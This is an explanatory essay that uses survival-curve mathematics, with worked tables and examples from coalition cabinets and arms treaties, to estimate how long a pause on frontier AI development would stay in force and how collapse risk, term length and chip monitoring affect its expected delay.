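# How long an AI pause would last: survival curves, collapse risk and expected delay

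## What a pause's survival curve measures

A pause on frontier AI development is a law, treaty or voluntary commitment that stops the companies with the most capable AI systems from building more capable ones for some period. Its supporters mostly want time for research into keeping AI systems under control and for governments to write laws and set up agencies. How much time a pause would provide is a separate question from whether it is a good idea.

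A pause can collapse before its stated term ends. A legislature can repeal it, a country can withdraw, and a company can train a forbidden system in secret. A five-year pause that may collapse early therefore lasts less than five years on average. As an illustration, if it were equally likely to run its full term or collapse after two years, it would last three and a half years on average. Statisticians in medicine and engineering face the same problem with patients and machine parts, and their basic tool is the survival curve, which gives the probability that something is still going after a given time.

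### What a pause restricts

In 2023 a group of forecasters, researchers and activists debated whether to pause AI. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's blog review of the debate, reports some agreement on what a working pause would involve. Governments would ban "frontier" models, such as any that take more computing power ("compute") to train than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would stay legal or need a regulator's review. Governments would enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips at home and refusing to export them to countries outside the agreement.

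*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, proposes a simpler version for the United States alone. Companies could use their compute only for inference, which means running finished models, for outside customers, and would have to leave the rest idle. They would keep earning revenue, but frontier training would stop. The proposal acknowledges that companies might still stockpile training data for later use, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

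Because of leaks like these, a pause's effective delay can be much shorter than the time it stays in force. Effective delay is how much later an AI capability arrives than it would have without the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days. Unless noted otherwise, everything below refers to the calendar time a pause stays in force.

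A slowdown is a different policy from a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but says this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable." The arithmetic also differs, because a pause is either in force or not, so any collapse happens at a definite moment, while a slowdown can loosen gradually for years without such a moment.

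### Four ways a pause can end

A pause *collapses* if it ends before the agreed date through repeal, open defection, or evasion large enough to restart frontier progress. Deciding when evasion is that large takes judgment, because a pause can still work despite some cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, on a proposed deal between the United States and China, assumes that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and that a cheating government would use the rest. Under this definition, that cheating would count as collapse only once the hidden chips had restarted frontier progress.

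A collapse is not always a mistake. The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Doing so before the agreed date would count as a collapse, even if the people who planned for it considered it prudent.

In a *planned expiry*, the ordinary case, the restrictions lapse on the set date. In a *replacement*, other rules take their place. The AI Futures Project sees its full pause as a stopgap until measures that let training resume are in place. David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, wanted a pause to last only until governments had built a monitoring agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. A *renewal* extends the term. Matthew Barnett, another participant, feared renewals because some temporary moratoria, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, became permanent.

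Planned expiry and renewal are easy to include in a calculation, since expiry sets the end date and renewal moves it. Replacement is harder to include, because counting it as a collapse ignores any delay the new rules produce, while counting it as a completed pause assumes the new rules are as strict as the old. Analysts usually treat a replaced pause as censored, which means they record that it lasted *at least* until the replacement and judge the new rules separately. This works only if replaced pauses were no closer to collapse than the others. If governments tend to replace pauses that are about to fail, the curve will overstate how long pauses last.

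### The survival curve and the collapse hazard

Let T be the collapse time, counted from the start of the pause: the moment at which it would collapse if no end date intervened. Nobody knows T in advance, so it is a random quantity. The survival curve is

S(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the pause is still in force at time t. It starts at 1, since every pause is in force on its first day, and it can only stay level or fall.

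The collapse hazard h(t) is the rate at which a pause that has survived to time t collapses at that time. Over a short interval Δ, a pause still alive at t collapses with probability of about h(t) × Δ. In terms of the curve,

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t), and so S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

Dividing by S(t) makes the hazard a rate among pauses that have lasted to time t, rather than a plain count of collapses. If the hazard is 2 percent a month in the thirtieth month, about two of every hundred pauses that reach that month collapse during it. S(t) gives the share of the original pauses that got that far. A pause can therefore have a low hazard in its later months even if it was unlikely to last that long.

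The hazard of a pause collapsing differs from the hazard of an AI catastrophe, which writers on AI sometimes also express as a monthly rate. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators might hold each company below a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. Its example has three frontier companies and a total risk of AI takeover of around 40 percent. As an illustration, three independent risks of 1 percent a month compound to about 40 percent in seventeen months, though the source does not spell out this calculation. That calculation measures the survival of human control over AI, whereas S(t) measures the survival of an agreement. A pause might be very likely to collapse next month while the risk of catastrophe in that month remains small, because developers would need time to build anything dangerous.

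### Expected calendar delay

Let L be the nominal length, the duration that the parties announce or agree. The pause stays in force until T or until L, whichever comes first, so its actual duration is min(T, L). The average of that duration is the expected calendar delay:

D(L) = E[min(T, L)].

To compute it, cut the term into thin slices of time. Each slice counts in full if the pause is still alive when it comes and counts for nothing otherwise. On average, then, the slice at time t contributes its own width multiplied by the probability of being alive, S(t) dt. Adding up the slices from the start to the nominal end gives

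D(L) = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt.

On a graph, this is the area under the survival curve between zero and L. The area between the curve and the line at 1 is the time lost to early collapse.

Medical statisticians call the same quantity restricted mean survival time. They use it when a trial ends while many patients are still alive. They can then estimate the average number of years lived out of the first five without the guesses about later years that an estimate of average remaining lifetime would require. Similarly, we can value a five-year pause without judging whether it could have lasted forty years.

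As L grows without limit, D(L) approaches the average collapse time, if that average is finite. For a given survival curve, no extension of the end date can produce more calendar delay than that average.

The worked example below uses a three-year pause with invented yearly probabilities. It assumes that the pause becomes somewhat more likely to collapse as it ages, and that within each year a collapse is equally likely at any time.

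| Year | Chance of surviving the year, if alive at its start | Chance of being alive at its end, S(t) | Average time in force during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.95 years |
| 2 | 80% | 72% | 0.81 years |
| 3 | 75% | 54% | 0.63 years |
| Whole term | | | 2.39 years |

Each figure in the third column is the product of the yearly survival chances so far, so the figure for the third year is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. Each figure in the last column is the average of S at the start and end of the year. The pause is more likely than not to last its full three years, but on average it ends a little over seven months early.

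Yearly probabilities don't specify when in a year a pause collapses, so they only give a range for D(3), from 2.16 years if every collapse came on the first day of its year to 2.62 years if every collapse came on the last.

The expected delay is 2.39 years. Pauses that last the full three years contribute 1.62 years of this, which is three years multiplied by the 54 percent chance of completing them. Pauses that collapse early contribute the other 0.77 years. Using only the first figure would treat a pause that collapses after two and a half years as if it had delayed nothing.

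### What an extra month is worth

Suppose the negotiators could ask for one more month. The extension adds a thin strip to the area under the curve, at its right-hand edge. The strip is one month wide and as tall as the curve at that point. In symbols,

dD/dL = S(L).

The marginal delay from extending a pause by a month is one month multiplied by the chance that the pause is still in force by then. In the example, extending a one-year pause by a month adds about 27 days of expected delay, and extending the three-year pause by a month adds about 16.

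The result holds only if the length demanded does not affect the hazard. A demand for ten years might provoke more opposition from the first day than a demand for two, or it might persuade companies to stop preparing for a restart. In either case, changing the end date would also move the early part of the curve, and the strip at the edge would no longer be the whole change.

Where the condition holds, the marginal delay stays between zero and one and never rises as L grows. A longer term therefore cannot reduce expected calendar delay, though each extra year adds at most as much as the year before it. An argument for a shorter pause then has to use a reason outside D(L), such as the pause's drawbacks or how it ends. The AI Futures Project gives one such reason, warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could drive very fast progress once the agreement dissolved.

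The value of an extension also depends on when people assess it. Before the pause begins, month 37 of the example adds about 16 days of expected delay. At the end of the third year, if the pause is still in force, the same month adds nearly its full length, because the risk of earlier collapse has passed. A pause that has already lasted to time t has probability S(L)/S(t) of lasting to L. Agreeing on four years at the outset gives the same expected delay as agreeing on three with a certain renewal for a fourth, as long as the hazard is the same under both. If renewal is uncertain, the shorter agreement adds the risk that nobody renews it.

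### The lengths people have proposed

Published proposals attach durations to several different things, and only some of these can stand in for L.

The best-known request for a pause was an open letter in 2023. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts, its signers, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Astral Codex Ten calls the letter a watered-down compromise. The organizers of the 2023 debate found nobody to defend a plain six-month pause, partly because most people thought the companies wouldn't be ready to start training their next big model within six months anyway.

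The longest pause with stated dates comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. A Japanese trade-press summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, describes two separate halts. The first stops development of new models in 2029 while the parties set up a joint regime, and ends when the regime replaces it. The second, from 2035 through 2039, holds AI at the level of top human experts, and the regime loosens that limit from 2040. The five-year figure comes from this second halt. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* instead describes a pause of "a couple of years," so a quoted length for this plan is hard to interpret without the dates.

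| Proposal | Length | What the length measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months | Nominal length | The Indian Express |
| Slower frontier progress, September 2026 | "an extra year or two" | Effective delay before critical capabilities | Amodei |
| Halt by the United States alone | About a year | Time China would need to catch up | AI Futures Project |
| Capability limit in *AI 2040* | Five years, 2035 through 2039 | Nominal length | ITmedia |
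| International halt without an end date | Until developers know how to build the systems safely | A condition, with no nominal length | Lifland |

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so a pause meant to deliver that might have to run longer. The year for an American halt is a limit that a competitor imposes. An agreement without an end date has no L, so the relevant figure is the ceiling, at least until somebody meets the agreement's condition.

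Early collapse matters much more for long proposals than for short ones. On the invented curve above, a six-month pause would lose less than five days on average, or 2.5 percent of its term, while the three-year pause would lose 20 percent. The chance of collapse was therefore a fairly minor issue for the 2023 letter, but it is a large part of what a five-year proposal is worth.

Explicit survival analysis seems to be rare in writing about AI pauses, where authors mostly discuss durability without numbers. *AI 2040* has a supplement titled "Deal Decline." The AI Futures Project says that domestic regulation has a fairly limited shelf life and that international agreements could buy years, potentially decades. Astral Codex Ten comes closest to giving a number. It names the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, compares nuclear arms treaties that held for decades with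 an Iran agreement that barely lasted two years, and concludes that a deal left to run for fifty years would probably fall apart. It advises getting what one wants from the agreement within a decade or two.

In the notation above, that judgment puts S(50) below one half, but a single point on the curve does not determine D(L). If S(50) were exactly one half and the hazard were constant, a ten-year pause would stay in force for 9.3 years on average. If instead half of all such deals collapsed at an even pace in their first two years and the rest held, the average would be 5.5 years.

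## If the risk of collapse stays constant

If the collapse hazard never changes, that one number determines the whole survival curve. A pause in its eighth year is as likely to collapse during the next month as a pause in its first. A constant hazard makes sense if collapses come from shocks that are equally likely every year, such as a change of government, a military crisis or the discovery of a secret training run. It may be less realistic if the risk changes as people learn from experience or lose patience.

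Starting with a constant hazard also makes sense statistically if we are willing to guess only how long a pause with no end date would last on average. Of all the curves with that average, the constant-hazard curve has the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, so using it adds the least to what we have already assumed.

### Evidence from coalition governments

Political scientists who study cabinets have argued about constant hazards for decades. Like a pause, a coalition government rests on an agreement that a partner can leave early. Early researchers tried to predict how long a cabinet would last from its attributes at formation, such as the number of parties. Browne, Frendreis and Gleiber (1986) complained in *Dissolution of Governments in Scandinavia* that ten years of this work had explained no more than about 30 percent of the variation. They borrowed a model from engineering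 in which shocks occur at random with a constant probability, and a cabinet falls when a shock makes a partner unwilling to continue. Earlier studies of twelve Western countries and of Italy had found roughly the pattern of endings that this model predicts.

Their own data on 93 governments in five Nordic countries fit the model less neatly. Some endings were as random as the model assumes: an Icelandic government ended with the prime minister's accidental death, and a Norwegian one resigned over a leaked state paper. But scandals and ill health accounted for only a quarter of the endings that did not involve an election. Economic issues figured in 37 percent of all endings, and those often grew out of quarrels that had been running for months. This weakens the idea that governments fall to sudden, random events, though the hazard could still be constant, since quarrels can also arise at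 a steady rate.

Scheduled elections ended over a third of the governments, and the model fitted best in Finland, where relatively few governments ended that way. For a cabinet, a scheduled election resembles a planned expiry, so it belongs with L rather than T. For a pause, an election is a risk with a known date, and an American pause that spanned several presidential elections would probably face a jump in its hazard after each one. A constant h can still represent the average hazard over the electoral cycle, which is tolerable for a ten-year pause but poor for an eighteen-month one.

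King, Alt and colleagues (1990), in *A Unified Model of Cabinet Dissolution in Parliamentary Democracies*, combined the two approaches. In their model, a cabinet's attributes help determine how long it lasts, while its random risk of falling stays constant throughout its tenure. Some critics replied that the risk rises with time, others that it falls. Alt and King (1994), in *Transfers of Governmental Power*, reexamined the data and found the risk constant for cabinets "across the theoretically most interesting range of durations."

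Cabinets are a loose analogy for an AI pause, because no foreign rival gains a decisive technology by waiting for a cabinet to fall. A constant hazard can also look right at first and later need revising. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed one in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* to explain how often AI agents fail at long tasks. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that their hazard probably falls as they work. We should therefore treat a constant hazard only as a starting point.

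### The formula and its ceiling

If h is the same at every moment, the integral in the general formula for the survival curve is just h multiplied by t, and so

S(t) = exp(−ht).

The expected calendar delay is then

D(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−ht) dt = (1 − exp(−hL)) / h.

As L grows, exp(−hL) approaches zero, so the expected delay approaches its upper limit of 1/h, which is 3.33 years at a hazard of 0.3 per year.

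People usually think in yearly probabilities, which differ slightly from rates. If p is the probability that a pause collapses within a year, then 1 − p is its chance of surviving the year, exp(−h), and

h = −ln(1 − p).

A 26 percent chance of collapse per year corresponds to a rate of about 0.30 per year. The rate is higher than the probability because a pause that collapses in January cannot collapse again in June. The two numbers are nearly equal when the risk is small, but a rate of 1 per year corresponds to a 63 percent chance of collapse within a year rather than certain collapse.

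The hazards in this table are illustrations, not estimates for any real proposal. Delays are in years.

| Hazard h, per year | Chance of collapse within a year | D(1) | D(2) | D(5) | D(10) | Ceiling 1/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 1.81 | 3.93 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 25.9% | 0.86 | 1.50 | 2.59 | 3.17 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

Raising the hazard tenfold, from the lowest to the highest, cuts the expected delay by about a third for a one-year pause and by more than four-fifths for a ten-year pause. Extending the pause from five years to ten adds 2.4 years of expected delay at the lowest hazard, seven months at the middle one and less than three days at the highest.

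The ceiling is an average, and most pauses would fall short of it. The half-life, the time by which half of all pauses have collapsed, solves exp(−ht) = 1/2, which gives ln 2 / h, or about 0.69/h. At a hazard of 0.3, the half-life is 2.3 years, a year less than the mean, because a few very long pauses raise the mean. Pauses that collapse before the half-life last 1.0 years on average. Those that survive past it last another 3.3 years on average from that point, since their hazard is unchanged, for a total of 5.6. The chance that a pause lasts more than three years is about 41 percent, so a negotiator would be wrong to infer from the average of 3.33 years that it will probably last that long.

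### How long a pause to ask for

Expected delay reaches 95 percent of the ceiling when exp(−hL) falls to 0.05, at L = ln 20 / h, or almost exactly 3/h. That is three years for a hazard of 1, ten years for 0.3 and thirty years for 0.1. Any extension beyond that length, even an indefinite one, adds at most one-twentieth of the ceiling to the expected delay.

Negotiators may care more about how much delay another year would add than about the ceiling on expected delay. A small extension to a pause of agreed length L adds exp(−hL) years of expected delay per year of extension. Once L exceeds ln 10 / h, or about 2.3/h, each extra year adds less than a tenth of a year, about five weeks, to the average pause. At a hazard of 0.3, that threshold is 7.7 years. If negotiators would have to concede much for an eighth or ninth year, it is probably not worth it.

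Both rules depend on the hazard, h. *AI 2040* puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent, according to Friedman's critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the hazard were constant, it would be −ln(0.52) / 10, or about 0.065 per year. The agreement would then stay intact for an average of 7.3 of its first ten years, and the ceiling on its expected duration would be about 15 years. Because the 48 percent includes serious impairment, the hazard of collapse alone should be somewhat lower and the ceiling higher.

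At a hazard of 0.065 per year, the proposals with the longest terms look reasonable. *Local detours on a narrow path* discusses a treaty plan that opens with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. That moratorium would last 11.2 years on average, nearly four years more than a 10-year one. At a hazard of 0.3, the second decade would add only about eight weeks to the average. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, and the value of those later decades depends even more on the hazard. People who disagree about whether such terms are worth demanding may be disagreeing about h.

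For a shorter agreement with an option to renew, the expected delay from renewal depends on when it is calculated. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends an international cap on training compute that would end after five years. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and if the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the deal by two years. At a hazard of 0.3, the option to extend adds four months of expected delay when the agreement is signed. If the agreement is still standing at the end of year five, the same extension adds a year and a half, the same as a new two-year pause. This is because a constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that five years of successful cooperation do not change the risk of collapse in the sixth.

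### Lowering the hazard or adding years

A negotiator with limited bargaining power might use it to seek either a longer term or a sturdier agreement, for instance one with better inspections. We can compare these options by doubling the term L in one case and halving the collapse risk h in the other.

The table below starts from a hazard of 0.3. All figures are expected delays in years.

| Nominal length | As it stands | Length doubled | Hazard halved |
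|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.50 | 2.33 | 1.73 |
| 5 years | 2.59 | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| 10 years | 3.17 | 3.33 | 5.18 |

A short pause usually ends because its term runs out, so extending the term helps more than lowering the hazard. A long pause usually collapses first, so doubling its term adds years that few pauses would reach, whereas halving the hazard also doubles the ceiling on the pause's expected length.

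Let x = exp(−hL/2), where h is the hazard and L is the planned length. Halving the hazard gives an expected delay of 2(1 − x)/h. Doubling the length gives (1 − x⁴)/h, which factors into (1 − x)(1 + x + x² + x³)/h. Halving the hazard therefore gives the longer delay when x + x² + x³ is less than 1, which happens when x is below about 0.544, or equivalently when L is above about 1.22/h. At a hazard of 0.3, that threshold is just over four years. When L is 2.3/h, an added year contributes little expected delay. At that length, halving the hazard raises expected delay by about half, while doubling the length raises it by a tenth.

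At the hazard of 0.065 implied by the *AI 2040* estimate, doubling a deal's length adds more to its average duration than halving its hazard, provided the deal is shorter than about 19 years. For a ten-year deal, doubling the length would raise the average duration from 7.3 years to 11.2, while halving the hazard would raise it only to 8.5. Negotiating ten more years might also be much easier than getting an inspection regime strong enough to halve the risk of collapse.

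### Adding up separate causes

A pause can collapse for several unrelated reasons, and Finke describes exits from past treaties that illustrate them. As the presidency changed hands, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, rejoined, and then gave notice again. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that the treaty kept it from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, both threats from outside the agreement. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty, after accusing the United States of breaking it.

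If each cause has its own constant hazard, the hazards add up:

h = h₁ + h₂ + h₃, and S(t) = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)t).

Suppose a pause faces a hazard of 0.12 per year from changes of government, 0.08 from an outside rival and 0.10 from discovered or alleged violations. The total hazard is 0.30 per year, so changes of government would cause 40 percent of collapses, the outside rival 27 percent and violations 33 percent. Yearly probabilities can't be added in this way. The three separate probabilities sum to 28.5 percent, but the chance of a collapse in the first year is 25.9 percent, because the sum double-counts cases in which more than one cause would have ended the pause that year.

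If perfect monitoring removed every collapse caused by violations, the hazard would fall to 0.20, the ceiling would rise from 3.33 years to 5, and a five-year pause would last 3.16 years on average instead of 2.59. Removing even the largest cause, domestic politics, would not halve the hazard. The calculation assumes that the other causes stay the same, which may be wrong, because a country that could no longer cheat might withdraw openly. Many real collapses also have several connected causes. Browne and colleagues found that nearly a third of the cabinets they studied fell to a chain of events, with as many as thirteen links.

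A notice period can delay a collapse caused by lawful withdrawal, but not one caused by secret cheating. Finke recommends that a country wishing to withdraw give four months' notice, since the quickest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. In the best case, where every collapse is a lawful withdrawal and the country obeys the rules until its notice expires, the requirement adds about three months to the average duration of a five-year pause at a hazard of 0.3. Adding the same four months to the pause's nominal length would add less than one month to the average. Finke also warns that an agreement that leaves states too little freedom makes violations more likely, so a very long notice period could lead countries to violate the agreement instead of withdrawing.

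### If the causes change during the pause

The main objection to assuming a constant hazard is that the causes of collapse change over five or ten years. In the first months, the most likely cause might be companies with idle chips pressing for repeal. Some years later, those companies may have found other business, but chips may have spread to countries that never signed.

Finke's typical case for withdrawal is one of these later dangers. A country outside the agreement, once far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit, which can hardly happen in the first month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges another danger, that a new approach to AI needing far less compute would evade an agreement built around monitoring chips. The hazard in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is an AI catastrophe rather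 than the collapse of a pause, but its model of pauses assumes that the time a follower needs to catch up changes with the date.

The AI Futures Project worries that the race would be faster after a collapse. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo roughly estimates that the parties might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He wants them to agree in advance that if the deal fails, they will destroy the data centers built after it was made. A larger stock of chips also makes defection more tempting, unless everyone is frightened enough of the danger to stay in the deal.

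The total hazard could still stay roughly constant. Pressure from companies might fade about as fast as outside rivals grow stronger, and S(t) depends only on the sum. But it would take some luck for these changes to cancel, and if the later dangers dominate, the hazard will rise.

If the objection is right and the hazard changes over the term, the chance of completing the pause still depends only on the average hazard. A five-year pause with an average hazard of 0.3 per year has a 22 percent chance of lasting to the end, whatever the order of the risks. Expected delay does depend on the order, but moderately. If the hazard is 0.2 for the first half of the five years and 0.4 for the second, the pause lasts 2.93 years on average. With the halves reversed, it lasts 2.30 years. The constant-hazard figure of 2.59 years is off by about four months in either case.

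The formula also gives bounds on the average length of a pause when the hazard varies. If the hazard never falls below some floor, the pause lasts no longer on average than one whose hazard stays at that floor. For example, a pause whose hazard never falls below 0.1 per year lasts at most ten years on average, even with no end date. If the hazard never exceeds 0.3 per year, a pause planned to last five years lasts at least 2.59 years on average.

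The objection rules out memorylessness, because a five-year-old pause is no longer equivalent to a new one once the causes of collapse change. The parties deciding whether to renew the pause would need to know its risk of collapse in year six, which they might not be able to estimate from the first five years.

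## If the risk of collapse rises with time

A pause can stop companies from training better models while they keep buying chips and finding better algorithms. If both accumulate, breaking the pause becomes more rewarding and easier to hide every year, so the hazard rises.

### Dry tinder

The AI Futures Project calls compute left unused during a pause "dry tinder" and warns about how fast AI would progress after a collapse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the people who wrote the *AI 2040* deal (Plan A), also treats dry tinder as making a collapse more dangerous. Neither argument implies that a collapse becomes more likely.

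Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that step. Under Plan A, software progress stops around 2030, but the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. This growth would speed up an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which AI systems improve AI software. The essay uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

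A government that cheated in 2030 would give its rivals months to notice and respond, but one that cheated in 2040 might win before anybody reacted. A government that suspected a rival of planning this would have a reason to go first. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try by then. Dangerous algorithms would accumulate, because Plan A lets companies research new ones as long as they publish them, and an international body then decides which to ban. A defector could use all the banned ones at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* reaches a related result with a game-theory model in which growing compute shortens the time a country has to respond to a secret advance.

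Plan A would back up its threat to destroy the new data centers by putting American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within easy reach of the other side. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centers as well. Both sides would also lose more by carrying it out later in the pause. In the first year there is little to destroy, but later they would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

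The speed-ups are probably too large. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research takes time regardless of compute. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips won't make it faster. The temptation to cheat would still grow with the stock of chips, but it might level off once such delays become the main limit on the speed of research.

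### Violations that need fewer chips

Better algorithms also make cheating easier to hide. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. (This is not Matthew Barnett, from the 2023 debate.) A pause that bans training runs above a compute limit must therefore keep lowering that limit, and inspectors must watch for smaller and smaller clusters of chips.

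Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 such chips when the pause begins. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of three each year, the run fits into a 10,000-chip facility after about two years. If it falls by a factor of sixty each year, the run fits in less than seven months. Barnett concludes that to hold AI back for more than a few months, governments would have to restrict some AI research as well as training.

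Growth in the stock of chips adds to the problem. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute. If that share stayed the same while the world's compute grew a hundredfold, the secret project's compute would also grow a hundredfold.

Politics may also raise the hazard, because public alarm can fade, presidents change, and the benefits people are giving up become easier to see.

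### The Weibull curve

Engineers often describe parts that wear out with the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/a)ᵏ).

The number a is a length of time. Whatever the value of k, about 37 percent of pauses last longer than a. The number k determines how the hazard changes with age:

h(t) = (k/a) × (t/a)ᵏ⁻¹.

If k is 1, the hazard is constant at 1/a. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. When k is 2, the hazard is proportional to the age of the pause, so it is twice as high after four years as after two. When k is 3, it is four times as high after four years as after two.

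The ceiling on expected calendar delay is the average collapse time,

a × Γ(1 + 1/k),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. For any k of at least 1, the gamma term lies between about 0.886 and 1. The ceiling is therefore never more than 12 percent below a, however steeply the hazard rises.

### Two pauses with the same average life

We can't estimate k from data on AI pauses, so the figures below are illustrative. They compare curves with the same average collapse time, 3.33 years, which is the ceiling for a constant hazard of 0.3. When k = 2, a must be 3.76 years to give this average. The hazard starts at zero and rises by about 0.14 each year, passing 0.3 after 2.1 years and reaching 0.71 after five.

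In the last row of the table, every pause collapses at exactly 3.33 years. Delays are in years.

| Collapse hazard | S(2) | S(5) | S(10) | D(1) | D(2) | D(5) | D(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 55% | 22% | 5% | 0.86 | 1.50 | 2.59 | 3.17 |
| Rising (k = 2) | 75% | 17% | 0.09% | 0.98 | 1.83 | 3.13 | 3.33 |
| Rising steeply (k = 4) | 92% | 3% | under 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.97 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
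| Fixed wall | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The rising hazard gives more expected delay than the constant hazard at every length in the table. If two pauses last equally long on average and one has a higher risk of collapse later on, it must have a lower risk early on. A two-year pause has a 75 percent chance of running its full term if k is 2, against 55 percent under the constant hazard. The survival curves cross at about 4.2 years, after which the pause with the rising hazard is less likely to still be in effect.

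For the same reason, extending an already long pause adds less expected delay when the hazard rises. With k = 2, expected delay reaches 95 percent of its ceiling at a nominal length of 5.2 years, compared with ten years under the constant hazard. Replacing a five-year term with an indefinite one adds less than two and a half months on average, compared with nine months under the constant hazard. If negotiators have to give something up for each extra year, a rising hazard is a reason to ask for fewer years.

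Renewals also lose value. Under the constant hazard, a two-year extension after year five is worth as much as a new two-year pause. With k = 2, the extension adds an average of one year, while a new two-year pause would last an average of 1.8 years. A pause has a 93 percent chance of surviving its first year, but one that has lasted five years has a 46 percent chance of surviving its sixth, so five years of successful cooperation would be poor evidence that the pause will last another.

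These results don't depend much on the Weibull formula. If the hazard never falls and the average collapse time is m, the expected delay D(L) is at least what it would be under a constant hazard with the same average collapse time, and at most the smaller of L and m. For a five-year pause with m equal to 3.33 years, expected delay is therefore between 2.59 and 3.33 years.

The assumption of equal averages matters, though, because people who warn about dry tinder are usually adding a later danger to the existing ones, not claiming that the early years are safer than everybody thought. If the hazard started at 0.3 and rose by 0.1 each year, the ceiling would drop from 3.33 years to 2.13. A five-year pause would last 2.06 years on average instead of 2.59. Short pauses would lose much less time, because they end before most of the added danger arrives. A one-year pause would be only about five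 days shorter on average.

A forecast for a single date can't tell us whether the hazard is rising. The 48 percent estimate that Friedman quotes from *AI 2040* fits both curves:

| If 48% of deals fail within ten years | Constant hazard | Rising hazard (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in the first three years | 18% | 6% |
| Average time intact, ten-year deal | 7.3 years | 8.2 years |
| Average time added by a second decade | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
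| Ceiling | 15 years | 11 years |

Someone who accepts the 48 percent and believes that the hazard rises should therefore rate a ten-year deal higher and a twenty-year deal lower. It would help if forecasters also gave the chance of failure within three years, since the two curves differ on it by a factor of three.

### A fixed wall

As k grows, collapses bunch more and more tightly around a. In the limit they all happen at one date, W, and

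D(L) = min(L, W).

If a pause is certain to hold until a fixed time and then collapse, each month added to its planned length adds a full month of delay up to that time and none after it. If the collapse comes at three years, a pause planned for five years and one planned for fifty both last three years.

A wall could exist if the pause depended on a technology that eventually stopped working. Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of compute at which a policy becomes ineffective its "enforcement breaking point." In the earlier illustration, satellite surveillance reached that point after about two years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress. Reaching it wouldn't end the pause by itself, because somebody would still have to cheat, and inspectors would still have informants and sales records.

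Planning around a wall is hard because nobody knows where it is. Barnett warns that governments may recognize such thresholds only after crossing them. If the wall is equally likely to be at two years or at five, each extra month between those dates adds half a month of expected delay. With many possible dates, D(L) is an average over all of them, and the survival curve slopes down gradually again even though each possible wall is sharp.

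### Whether monitoring can keep up

The main counterargument is that enforcement may improve during the pause. Tools for monitoring what chips are doing are still prototypes and demonstrations, according to Barnett, so there is plenty of room for progress. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better tools to let permitted AI work continue under inspection, which would make a pause cheaper and easier to support. The AI Futures Project lists time to set up and improve regulations as one advantage of long international agreements.

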